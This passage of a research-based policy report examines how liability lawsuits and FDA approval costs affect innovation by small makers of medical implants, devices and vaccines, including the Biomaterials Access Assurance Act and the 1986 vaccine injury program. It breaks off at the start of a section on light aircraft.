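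Still, patients could have had all the existing implants they needed even as new ones stopped appearing. Finding and testing a substitute material takes engineers away from new products. In 1994 the president of Meadox Medicals, a device maker, asked Congress how her company could set aside scarce material for research when a surgeon needed its products to save a life that day. She had an interest in the bill, as did most of the industry's witnesses, but the trade-off she described would reduce patents without causing a shortage of existing implants.

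Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, so Galasso and Luo also counted applications to the FDA for the highest-risk class of devices. Their preferred estimate is that applications for implants fell by 50%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 36% fall in patents. This result is less secure than the one for patents, because it is only weakly significant until they match each implant with a similar device and drop two pacemaker categories with unusually many applications. Patents in the most-cited fifth also fell, so the lost inventions were not all trivial.

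They roughly estimate that the missing devices would have been worth $4.1bn to $11.9bn a year, based on later estimates of what hospitals and patients gain from one more choice of hip, knee, pacemaker or heart catheter. That sum doesn't fully subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Vitek's jaw implant would have been included as a success in any count of device launches in 1983.

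### What the 1998 law changed

Congress included protection for suppliers in a broader liability bill that President Clinton vetoed in 1996, then passed the protection separately as the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the act, a company that supplies raw materials or parts for an implant is liable to an injured patient only if it made or sold the implant, or if what it delivered did not meet the agreed specifications.

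Courts already excused most suppliers, so the act mainly lowered the cost of being sued. A supplier can ask to be dismissed at the start of the case, and the judge decides from written statements. Until then, the patient's lawyers generally cannot demand documents or testimony from the supplier, except on whether the material met its specifications. The implant maker can also agree to run this part of the supplier's defence, and Campillo and Costello (2000) saw signs in an early case that makers could invoke the act for their suppliers. By 2016, according to Galasso and Luo, suppliers had relied on the act in five cases and won them all.

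The act lets a court treat a supplier as the implant maker if the two share an owner and the maker cannot pay, so that a large company cannot use a small one to avoid liability.

Implant patenting by American companies began to recover soon after 1998. Four or five years later, it had returned to its pre-1990 level relative to patenting for other devices. It never rose above that level to make up for the lost years, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the inventions were lost rather than postponed.

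The study does not attribute the whole recovery to the act. The difference in implant patenting before and after the act is significant only at the 10% level. By 1998 device makers had also spent years finding other suppliers and materials, and offering the remaining suppliers stronger guarantees. The study has no comparison group of implant makers whose suppliers stayed exposed to lawsuits, so it can't separate the act's effect from the effect of these efforts. Both the recovery and its greater size among American companies than foreign ones are consistent with the act having worked.

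Protecting suppliers can hurt patients, especially when the implant maker is small. Five Democrats on the House committee, including Nadler, dissented from its 1998 report. They thought that the bill would protect even a supplier that knew its material would cause injury, and that device makers could solve the problem by indemnifying suppliers or adding them to their insurance policies. Kent's start-ups were the firms that could not do this. The act as passed partly addresses the first complaint. After a verdict against the implant maker, a patient who is unlikely to recover the full damages has 90 days to ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case, and must show that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm.

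Patients with silicone breast implants kept their right to sue suppliers, because Congress excluded them from the act. Other patients can no longer get compensation from a careful supplier when a small maker goes bankrupt. Courts had mostly reached the same result in the Vitek cases, but only after DuPont had paid to defend hundreds of them.

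## How do lawsuits and safety approval together affect small device makers?

Implant makers lost access to materials because their suppliers feared lawsuits. Device makers also face lawsuits themselves, and many need the FDA's permission before they can sell anything. Either burden could keep a small firm out of the market, so anyone who studies only one may attribute the other's effect to it.

Federal approval of a device can block lawsuits under state law. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The costs below are averages from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage device firms. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses the survey to compare the classes. The firms estimated their own costs and may have had an interest in reporting high figures.

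| Class | Examples | What the maker needs before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements | Protection from lawsuits under state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III, highest risk | Pacemakers | Premarket approval, with clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | $75m | Strong for features the FDA reviewed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 |
| II, moderate risk | X-ray machines | Proof that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24m | Often substantial until a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, patchy since |
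| I, lowest risk | Tongue depressors | Usually just registration | Low | None |

A small firm with a Class III device therefore gets legal protection only by paying for the most expensive approval, while a firm with a simpler device pays less at the start but has less protection afterwards.

### Lawsuits against the largest makers

The main study of lawsuits against device makers themselves is *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, which Galasso and Luo published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026. They followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020 across 2,089 narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves. For each year, they recorded whether a firm applied to the FDA to sell a new device in each category it worked in.

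They then matched these records to mass lawsuits. US federal courts gather similar claims from around the country before one judge, and about 96% of them end there in dismissal or settlement. The firms faced 215,483 such claims in 37 groups. The claims involved 16 of the 45 firms but only 28 of the product categories.

In a year without active lawsuits, a firm in those categories had a 37% chance of filing an application for at least one new device. During the lawsuits, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. A typical group of lawsuits took seven years. A firm would file applications in about 1.5 of those seven years, compared with about 2.6 if there were no lawsuits.

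Applications fell quickly, stayed low during the lawsuits and recovered from about the second year after the lawsuits ended. The pattern was the same in short and long cases, and applications fell about as much at firms that won as at firms that settled. Firms seem to have been waiting for their cases to close so that nobody could use a redesign against them in court, a worry that people in the industry described to Galasso and Luo. If firms had only needed time to design something safer, those in long cases should have recovered before the end.

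The defendants' slowdown was limited to the product category involved in the lawsuits. Firms in that category that were not sued also slowed down, by about 6 percentage points. The defendants launched as many devices as before in their other categories, including closely related ones, and slightly more elsewhere in the same medical specialty. Their patenting did not fall and may have risen, though Galasso and Luo could match patents to product categories only roughly. A larger share of the patents concerned safety during the lawsuits, and that share returned to normal afterwards.

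Later devices also seem to have been safer. Galasso and Luo found that the share of a device's reported problems involving death or injury, rather than just a malfunction, was 21 percentage points lower for devices launched during the lawsuits and 47 points lower for devices launched after them. They had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not work out the risk per patient. The share would also fall if doctors stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

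### Was it the lawsuits or the bad device?

A dangerous device can both bring lawsuits and drive away buyers, and either could reduce launches. When Galasso and Luo compared each category with the same firm's most closely related products in the same year, the fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and was only weakly significant. They therefore looked for differences in lawsuit risk that were unrelated to a firm's own plans, and found two in how the government regulates devices.

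From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices report injuries and other problems in quarterly summaries instead of one by one, because its staff could not keep up. The summaries never entered the public database, and few people knew about them until Kaiser Health News revealed the program in 2019. By then the FDA had received 5.8 million reports this way on about 100 product categories, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period.

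Lawyers for injured patients search the public database of device problem reports for possible cases. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely and hidden reports did not. So two firms with equally troublesome devices could face different risks of a lawsuit, depending on whether their reports were public. Firms that faced more lawsuits for this reason launched fewer devices.

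Firms could choose whether to send summaries, and their reasons for doing so might also affect their launches. Galasso and Luo therefore ran another version based on which firms probably knew about the program, rather than which chose to use it. The FDA had told makers in 12 categories about it in 1997, and firms already working in those categories were much more likely to use it later. The result was in the same direction. However, doctors can also read the public database, so a firm whose reports stayed hidden may have kept launching products because it kept its customers, not because of any effect on lawsuits.

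The other difference came from the Supreme Court, which held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks state-law claims over features that the FDA has already reviewed in a Class III device, usually its design. Supporters of this rule argue that the FDA weighs a device's benefits and risks for all patients, while a jury sees one patient the device injured. The ruling did not cover Class II devices, because the FDA had checked only that each was equivalent to an older device.

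Galasso and Luo compared Class III devices with the Class II devices that had the most injury reports. After the 2008 ruling, the yearly chance of active lawsuits fell by 3 percentage points for Class III devices relative to the Class II devices. Before the ruling, lawsuits reduced the chance of a Class III launch by 12 percentage points. Afterwards, the remaining lawsuits made no measurable difference, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing mistakes, which have less bearing on a firm's next design. But the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

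Taken literally, the estimates from all these tests imply that a lawsuit lowers the chance of a launch by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. They support the claim that lawsuits reduce launches, but the 40% figure from the simpler comparison is a better guide to how much.

### The missing small firms

The sample contains no small firms. Galasso and Luo started with the 30 largest listed device companies, which made about 80% of all listed device companies' sales, and added others from trade magazines' rankings of the biggest makers, for a total of 45. These firms bought 254 smaller ones during the period. Galasso and Luo included the acquired firms' records only from the year of purchase, which leaves out their years as independent companies.

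The lawsuits in the study are also mass proceedings, which small firms rarely face. A mass proceeding requires many injured patients, so the product must have sold widely. In 2018, about 3% of federal product liability cases against device makers, or roughly 1,000, were outside mass proceedings, and Galasso and Luo estimate that patients filed another 525 or so in state courts. Most lawsuits against small makers are probably outside mass proceedings, and the study leaves those out.

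A large company in a seven-year lawsuit over one product loses nearly three years' worth of launches in one category, while the rest of its business carries on. A firm with a single product has no other category to rely on. It also has to pay its lawyers, and it may not survive if it stops improving its product for seven years. The finding that lawsuits have only local effects is therefore reassuring about device innovation as a whole but much less so about small defendants, for whom nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate.

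### When approval became cheaper

Better evidence about small firms comes from changes in approval requirements. Rogers studied what happened after the FDA moved types of device to a lower regulatory class. He compared each type with others that had similar patenting but stayed in their class, others that treated similar ailments, and others that the FDA moved later.

The FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. The timing usually had little to do with new technology. The FDA took ten years to move contact lenses, for example, largely because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

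Patent filings for these device types then rose by about 140% relative to the comparison group, and applications to the FDA rose by about 315%. Applications jumped at once, partly because firms brought out finished products they had held back or were already selling in Europe. Patent filings rose more gradually, which suggests new research. The increase was about two-thirds as large under a narrower count of patents, so some of the growth was probably in products that accompany the devices, such as drugs.

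Inexperienced firms responded most. Rogers measured experience by the total time a firm had spent waiting for FDA decisions. Applications rose by roughly 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms, a percentage inflated by their low starting base, and by 50% among the most experienced. A device type attracted a firm that was new to the FDA about once in 14 years before the change and about once in two years after it. Established firms new to that type of device entered more often in both periods, at about 0.3 a year before the change and 1.7 a year after.

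Smaller firms also increased their patenting more than larger ones. But Rogers had asset data only for publicly listed companies, so his smallest group is the bottom third of those companies and leaves out most start-ups. His experience measure is probably a better guide to young firms, although it omits those with no experience.

Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants to see whether the newcomers were subsidiaries of larger companies. Only one was a subsidiary, the median founding year was 2011, and larger companies had bought two of the 20 within 13 years.

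Rogers argues that legal protection changed little when these devices moved down a class, because the FDA usually attaches specific safety rules to such a device and courts have often accepted those rules as grounds for preemption. If Rogers is right, the increase in entry came from cheaper approval alone. If some makers did lose protection, small firms entered despite greater liability, and cheaper approval had a larger effect than it appears.

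Moving devices from Class III to the looser Class II may have harmed some patients. In Rogers's preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a very low starting point, though he cannot tell how much of the rise came from wider use of the devices. After the move, the share of reported problems that were serious tended to rise for device types that had existed for less than about 30 years and to fall for older ones. The 30-year cutoff is a rough estimate from few device types, but the pattern suggests that looser approval is riskier for newer technology.

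### When approval went and liability grew

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA stopped requiring clearance for many Class II devices, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Their makers no longer had to pay for clearance, but they also could no longer cite it as a defense in court.

The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Total patenting also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Rogers estimates that reported hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would have been without the change. Deaths probably fell as well. Serious problems were rare to begin with, at about one every two years per device type.

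The injury figures need careful interpretation because the FDA's database began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, which raised the counts for every device. But reports from hospitals, patients and others also fell for the deregulated devices. Injuries still fell when Rogers divided them by the number of medical procedures, which he could do for 15 device types. Recalls began to decline about seven years after deregulation and eventually fell to about half the comparison group's level.

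Rogers argues that firms took more care because patients could now sue them more easily. If he is right, large firms should have improved most, since bankruptcy limits what a small firm can lose. The results fit this prediction. Among listed firms, the chance of filing at least one patent that mentioned safety rose by over 150% for the larger ones and by less for the smaller ones. Serious injuries involving the smaller firms' products also fell by less.

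This is the most direct evidence on how safety investment varies with the size of a device firm, and it supports the judgment-proof argument. Even the smallest third of listed companies have more money than a start-up with a few hundred thousand dollars. If bankruptcy explains the gap between the groups, start-ups should have improved safety even less, but Rogers has no data on them. He also reports that bankruptcies rose sharply relative to injury claims in the device industry. He based that ratio on keyword searches of a news and legal database, which don't show that any particular claim caused a bankruptcy.

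A deregulation in 2015 helps test whether liability made the earlier devices safer. That year the FDA dropped approval requirements for more than 200 other Class II device types. Most of these already had little protection from lawsuits because the Supreme Court had weakened the Class II defence in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), so approval became cheaper while liability stayed about the same. If cheaper approval or extra competition had made the earlier devices safer, these devices should have become safer too. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls, which suggests that liability caused the earlier improvement.

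The 1996 ruling is also a problem for his explanation. Devices that the FDA released in 1998 had already lost part of their protection from liability in 1996, along with other Class II devices. Their release therefore changed liability less than his explanation requires, so something else may have produced part of the safety gain.

### Being first in a new category

Rogers's evidence concerns established types of device. Approval seems to be harder for new types, which a small innovator may want to create. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 1977 and 2007. The sample contained 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), a trade report on an early version of the paper.

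The first firm in a category waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the firms that followed. Firms in the survey that gave the $75m figure put the total cost of developing and testing a Class III device at about $94m. Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs at least 7% of that total, which would be over $6m.

Small firms were less likely to pioneer new devices. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' summary of Stern's work, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This is what one would expect if delay hurts firms most when they depend on investors' money.

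The delay arose mainly because the FDA did not yet know how to judge the evidence and the first applicant did not know what evidence to collect. The novelty of the technology had little to do with it. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. A regulator can therefore shorten this delay for small firms by publishing clear instructions early, without lowering safety standards.

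Stern's result doesn't prove that approval keeps small firms from going first, because the first firm also faces an unusual legal risk. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Either approval or this legal risk could lead a cautious small firm to let a larger one go first.

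Small device makers are at a disadvantage even when the regulator treats them the same as large companies, because large companies have other products to sell while they wait. In one European dataset in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of device rules, assessing a product's technical file took a median of 14.3 months for small and medium-sized companies and 13.7 months for large ones.

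Still, many small firms do get their devices authorised. Of 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2025, start-ups made about 65% and large established companies 27%, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. These counts don't show how many start-ups gave up before applying.

### Which cost weighs more on small firms?

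For devices of low or moderate risk, approval appears to burden new firms more than liability does. The best evidence comes from comparing Rogers's three sets of changes, since each combined approval and liability differently. The last column uses one measure, the number of new firms filing patents on that type of device.

| Change | Cost of approval | Liability | New firms filing patents |
|---|---|---|---|
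| Class III to Class II | Fell sharply | Changed little | +164% |
| Class II to Class I, 1996 and 1998 | Fell | Rose | +72%, but only +14% in the first two years |
| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Fell | Changed little | +40% to +100% in the first two years |

In 1996 and 1998, approval costs fell while liability costs rose, and more firms entered. The saving on approval must have mattered more to new firms than the extra liability. Bankruptcy may be part of the reason, since it limits what a firm with few assets can lose in a lawsuit, whereas the firm must pay for approval before its first sale.

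Liability still mattered, though. New firms responded much faster in 2015, when liability did not rise, than they had in the 1990s. Rogers describes the later increase as a near doubling, but also as about five extra firms a year on a base of 11.9, which is closer to 40%. Either figure is well above the 14% increase in the 1990s, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Greater liability may have discouraged entry in the 1990s, but the difference could also reflect different devices and a different decade, and two years is a short time to judge entry.

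A rough cost comparison also supports this. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability costs device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue. For a firm with $10m of annual sales, that is at most $380,000 a year. At that rate, its liability costs would take over 60 years to reach $24m, the average cost of meeting Class II requirements. But a small firm's liability costs are not spread evenly over time.

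The ranking could be different for high-risk devices that reach the market without premarket approval, because they cause injuries more often and *Riegel* does not protect their makers. These include some Class II devices, such as those with thousands of injury reports that Galasso and Luo used as their comparison group. The deregulated devices in Rogers's study caused so few serious injuries that their makers could take on more liability at little cost, but a small firm selling a riskier product could not count on its liability costs staying low.

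## Did lawsuits drive vaccine makers out, and did protection bring small developers in?

When the FDA loosened its rules for devices, makers often lost some legal protection at the same time, so the effects of regulation and liability are hard to separate. The effect of liability is easier to isolate for vaccines, because in 1986 Congress moved most injury claims against makers of childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts without changing the approval rules.

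Few vaccine makers remained by 1986. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that in that year one company made the polio vaccine, one made the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and two made DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) counts 26 licensed vaccine manufacturers in the United States in 1967 and 12 in 2002.

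### How vaccine makers came to fear the courts

Even a perfectly made vaccine injures a few people. American courts traditionally did not call such a vaccine defective if the maker gave a proper warning, and warning the doctor was usually enough. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes how a federal appeals court departed from this rule in 1974. A young girl had developed polio after receiving an oral vaccine at a county clinic in Texas. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had shipped the vaccine to the state health department with a warning in the package. The court held Wyeth liable anyway, because the company knew that patients at such clinics got no individual medical advice. Three years later the same court extended the ruling to a vaccine that a pediatrician had given in his own office.

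In 1976, the government wanted to vaccinate almost everyone against swine flu, but manufacturers could not get insurance at a price they would accept and refused to carry the risk themselves. Congress made the federal government the defendant in injury lawsuits instead. More than 45 million people were vaccinated, and about one in 100,000 developed a nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government paid claimants over $73m, or less than $2 per person vaccinated, but manufacturers could not have known beforehand that the cost would be so low.

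Lawsuits over the whooping cough (pertussis) part of the DTP vaccine came later. It had long been associated with convulsions and other neurological illness. Between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73, and the average amount claimed rose from $10.8m to $46.5m. By 1986, patients were filing 255 lawsuits a year, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Payments were a small fraction of the claims, averaging about $420,000 in 2008 dollars between 1980 and 1985.

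### How much of the price was liability?

Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, estimated what the lawsuits cost by comparing the price of DTP with that of DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis component. That component costs very little to make. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, and the two prices stayed close until 1982. Then the price of DTP rose sharply. Manning treated the gap as the cost of liability, which by this method accounted for up to 90% of the DTP price. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, put the share at nearly 96% at its peak in 1986.

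Those figures are probably too high. DTP had only two makers by 1986, and companies with little competition can charge more whether or not anyone sues them. The price gap between DTP and DT also outlasted most of the lawsuits. In 1995, after seven years of legal protection, DTP still cost $7.73 a dose before tax in 2008 dollars. DT had cost 78 cents in 1988, or about $1.40 in 2008 dollars, and had risen only slightly since. Some of the remaining gap may reflect older injuries that could still lead to lawsuits, but makers' pricing power is at least as plausible an explanation.

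Higher prices may also have kept children from getting vaccinated. When a maker must compensate injured patients, the price of the vaccine includes a kind of compulsory insurance. If parents valued that insurance, demand would have held up as the price rose. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers*, found no sign that they valued it. The paper estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. News of the injuries could have frightened parents too, so the higher price may not explain the whole fall.

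### What the 1986 Act changed

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act created a no-fault program, which began in October 1988. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Officials called special masters at the US Court of Federal Claims decide the case.

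A petitioner has to prove only that the vaccine caused the injury. Even this proof isn't needed if an official table lists the injury for that vaccine and the injury began within the time the table allows. The program pays for medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 each for pain and suffering and for a death. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyers even when the claim fails.

A tax on each dose pays for all this. At first the government set the tax to match each vaccine's expected liability costs, so it was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. Since 1998 the tax has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine covers. Under either system, every maker of the same vaccine pays the same tax, so a company can't lower its tax by making its version safer than a rival's.

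A family that accepts an award gives up the right to sue. One that rejects the decision can still sue, but only over avoidable injuries caused by the maker's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and it cannot use some common arguments, such as failure to warn.

The program compensates patients much more cheaply than lawsuits did. Manning estimated that each dollar reaching a patient in the early 1980s cost the makers between $7 and $22 in legal and administrative expenses. From 1989 to 2009 the program paid patients about $2.3bn and lawyers about $140m, or 6 cents per dollar paid to patients, though this excludes the cost of running the program.

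### Prices and safety after 1988

New DTP lawsuits fell to 50 in 1989. Lederle, one of the manufacturers, cut its price, citing the decline in lawsuits and the new program. Even with the $4.56 tax, its DTP vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986.

Philipson and colleagues found the same pattern across the market. The pre-tax, inflation-adjusted price of DTP fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. Prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines, which had also faced heavy liability, fell by 22% to 31%. Prices of DT and oral polio vaccine, which had faced much less, stayed level or rose. Since only the vaccines with the greatest liability became cheaper, the Act is a more likely cause than a general market change.

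Whether the vaccines became less safe is harder to establish. Philipson and colleagues argue that FDA rules already require more safety than lawsuits would bring about, so removing the lawsuits would not affect safety. They compared reports of harmful reactions to five childhood vaccines introduced before the program and eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

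The data can't show that safety stayed the same. The reporting system began only in 1990, so this comparison is between different vaccines, not the same vaccine before and after the law. It also relies on voluntary reports that nobody checks for cause, and on the number of children of the right age instead of the doses they received. The resulting rates can be misleading. DTaP, which replaced DTP and which Philipson and colleagues themselves describe as safer, has 8.4 reports per 100,000, about twice the figure for DTP.

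### Did the lawsuits cause the exits?

In 1985 many people blamed the courts for the shrinking number of vaccine makers. *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), an article in the policy magazine Regulation, warned that liability law could make existing and promising new vaccines unavailable. Danzon and Pereira tested this idea using the dates of all 241 vaccine licences the US government granted between 1901 and 2003, of which 179 had ended by 2003.

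| Maker | Licences given up | Left the vaccine business |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 11 in 1970 | 1970 |
| Dow Chemical | 11 in 1977–81 | 1978 |
| Texas Department of Health Resources | 7 in 1977–81 | 1979 |
| Pfizer | 4 in 1977–81 | 1979 |
| Parke-Davis | 16 in 1977–81 | 1981 |
| Eli Lilly | 14 in 1977–81 | 1988 |

The three DTP makers faced only four lawsuits in 1980, so the later surge can't explain most of these exits. A company may stop selling a vaccine before it gives up the licence, so the actual exits may have been even earlier. Danzon and Pereira are not entirely consistent, since they also write that three of the four pertussis makers left after the lawsuits of the 1980s.

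Earlier fear of liability may have contributed to the wave of exits from 1977 to 1981. The exits followed the Texas polio ruling, the swine flu dispute and a general shortage of product liability insurance in the mid-1970s, which Danzon and Pereira mention as a possible cause.

Their main explanation is that vaccines have high fixed costs and few buyers. Suppose buyers need 10 million doses a year, a licensed factory costs $10m a year to run, and each extra dose costs $1 to make. A single maker breaks even at $2 a dose, while two makers splitting the market equally need $3. But once both have paid for their factories, either would rather sell a dose at $1.50 than not sell it. Bidding pushes the price towards $1, and both lose money until one of them leaves.

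An expected liability cost of $5 a dose raises the lowest price either maker would accept to $6, and each still loses up to $10m a year. Liability that grows with sales therefore raises the price but doesn't give makers another reason to leave, as long as buyers still want the vaccine. Liability can drive makers out if much of its cost is fixed, as with a legal defence, or if one bad year could cost more than a company can insure.

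The licence data fit this account. Each additional competitor selling the same vaccine raised the yearly chance that a product would leave the market by about 3%, and a sole supplier's product was less than half as likely to leave as one with competitors. Influenza vaccine makers faced the same pressures without a surge of lawsuits. Two of the four companies making the vaccine for the United States in 1999, Parkedale and Wyeth, dropped out after the FDA found fault with their manufacturing. Parkedale wrote off about $45m rather than upgrade its plant.

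The data are less informative about liability itself. Exits became more common after the mid-1960s, when courts adopted strict liability, the government began buying vaccines for poor children, and the FDA tightened its standards. Danzon and Pereira cannot separate the effects of these three changes. They found that coverage by the 1986 program had no significant effect on exits, but several of the covered vaccines had only one or two makers left by then, and sole suppliers rarely leave, so their test had little chance of detecting an effect. Liability probably made some companies leave sooner, but the market could support only one or two makers of each vaccine anyway.

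### Did protection lead to new vaccines?

The best-known evidence on innovation is Finkelstein's 2003 working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*. Finkelstein counted new clinical trials, the last and most expensive stage of development, for vaccines against each disease from 1983 to 1999. She compared diseases whose vaccines had become more profitable because of a government policy with diseases that no policy had affected. Trials for the first group rose by about 1.2 a year per disease, from about 0.5, which she describes as a 2.5-fold increase.

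That figure combines the effects of three policies. A 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccination both enlarged the market. The 1986 Act cut the liability cost of each dose and made it more predictable. When Finkelstein estimated the two kinds of policy separately, the Act added about 0.8 trials a year per disease, roughly half the effect of the policies that enlarged the market.

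Of the four groups of diseases the Act covered, trials rose for pertussis and for diphtheria and tetanus, but not for polio or for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). If relief from liability had caused the increase, trials for MMR should have risen too, because its tax of $4.44 shows that the government expected nearly as much liability from it as from DTP. Diphtheria and tetanus vaccines carried little liability even before the Act. Trials for them may have risen only because Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease it covered, so a trial of a new DTP vaccine counted toward both groups that rose.

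Scientific advances may also explain the pertussis trials. A 1985 Institute of Medicine report listed pertussis, but not diphtheria, tetanus, polio, measles, mumps or rubella, among the diseases for which a better vaccine was feasible within ten years. Finkelstein accounted for this by comparing the affected diseases with others on the same list, and her overall result held. However, her estimate of the Act's effect depends heavily on one vaccine, which was both the most litigated and ready for replacement.

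Kim and colleagues examined the Act with data from 1980 to 1995 and found no significant effect on clinical trials or prices. Output of each protected vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year, mostly three or more years after the change. Medicare's coverage of hepatitis B and flu vaccines had an effect three to six times as large, adding as many as 20 million doses and about three trials a year.

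The two studies may disagree about trials because they counted them differently. Kim and colleagues left out trials of vaccines that combine several of their categories, but such trials made up most of the increase in Finkelstein's data. Their comparison group also included single vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which presumably had the same protection as MMR because Philipson and colleagues list them as subject to the same tax. Including these vaccines would hide some of the Act's effect on trials, and could exaggerate its effect on output if doctors were switching from the single vaccines to MMR.

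Both studies found that a larger market did more for vaccine development than protection from lawsuits. The Act may have encouraged companies to test improved versions of one vaccine, but there is no good evidence that it increased innovation more broadly.

### What small developers gained

None of these studies compares small developers with large ones, but some of their results bear on the question because biotechnology firms and universities do much of the early work on vaccines. If protection had encouraged them, patents and animal tests should have increased. Finkelstein found no sign of this under the three policies, and for most of her estimates she could rule out an increase of more than 0.7 patents or animal trials a year per disease. Her data on animal trials are incomplete, since companies publicise them less, and firms in this industry often rely on secrecy instead of patents.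 She thinks companies responded mainly by testing existing ideas in people.

Established manufacturers also sell nearly all vaccines, and the top four had over 95% of the US market. Finkelstein notes that they almost always bought other developers' successful projects before approval. One likely reason is that the FDA requires vaccine companies to start building manufacturing capacity before approval, which start-ups can rarely afford. Danzon and Pereira found that later entrants were more likely to be bought, and suggest that many were small firms formed to develop new technology.

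A small developer that sells its project before launch never faces a patient's lawsuit, but liability still lowers the price it can get. If a buyer expects to earn $100m from a vaccine and pay $30m in claims, it will offer at most $70m. A law that removed the claims could raise the offer by up to $30m. No study has measured whether this happened after 1986.

The other available evidence suggests that protection from lawsuits benefited companies that already dominated a market more than newcomers. When Kim and colleagues split their sample by type of market, any additional investment under the Act came only from vaccines with a single maker. Under the Medicare policies, investment also rose in markets with several makers, and it rose more where competition was stronger, so a growing market seems to have attracted rivals too.

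### The program in 2025 and 2026

The program has paid out about $5bn since 1988. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Mulls Adding Autism Symptoms to Vaccine Injury List* (September 2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering ways to let people with autism claim. By 2010, families had already filed more than 5,000 claims relating to autism, and bodies including the Institute of Medicine and the FDA had stated that thiomersal, a vaccine preservative, does not cause it.

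By March 2026 the health department was drafting a wider injury table. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) estimates potential claims from existing diagnoses at almost $100bn, or more likely $250bn, while the program's fund holds $4.7bn. Awards for 2% to 5% of profound autism cases would empty the fund. KFF Health News's *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* reports that the department must publish any new table for public comment before adopting it.

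COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate federal compensation program for emergency products. HHS also plans an injury table for them, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act*, a U.S. House bill drafted in July 2026, would let COVID-19 vaccine recipients claim compensation from the 1986 program instead.

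If the fund ran out, Congress would presumably have to raise the tax, find the money elsewhere or let families return to the courts. Lederle warned in 1990 that the liability of the early 1980s would return if the program faltered. Developers may already be reacting to that prospect, but no published study appears to have measured whether they are. Finkelstein's data end in 1999, Danzon and Pereira's in 2003, and Kim and colleagues' in 1995.

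The effect on safety may also become harder to measure. In October 2026 the department announced a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying for reports will probably increase their number even if vaccines are no more dangerous than before.

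## What do light aircraft and drones show about small manufacturers?

Congress protected American makers of light aircraft from some lawsuits in 1994. Manufacturers shipped 928 aircraft that year, down from about 18,000 in 1978, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. General aviation means all civil flying except the airlines, so these totals include business jets. Sales of piston-engine planes, the kind most private pilots fly, fell more steeply, from about 14,000 to 555, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005), a law review article.

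### Why sales collapsed

The three big makers, Beech, Cessna and Piper, blamed the courts for their troubles. A study for their trade association found that claims and legal defence cost the industry $24m in 1976 and $210m in 1986. In 1987 the three companies said product liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Cessna, which had been the world's largest maker of piston planes, stopped building them in 1986. Its chief executive later said the only reason was unlimited exposure to lawsuits. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

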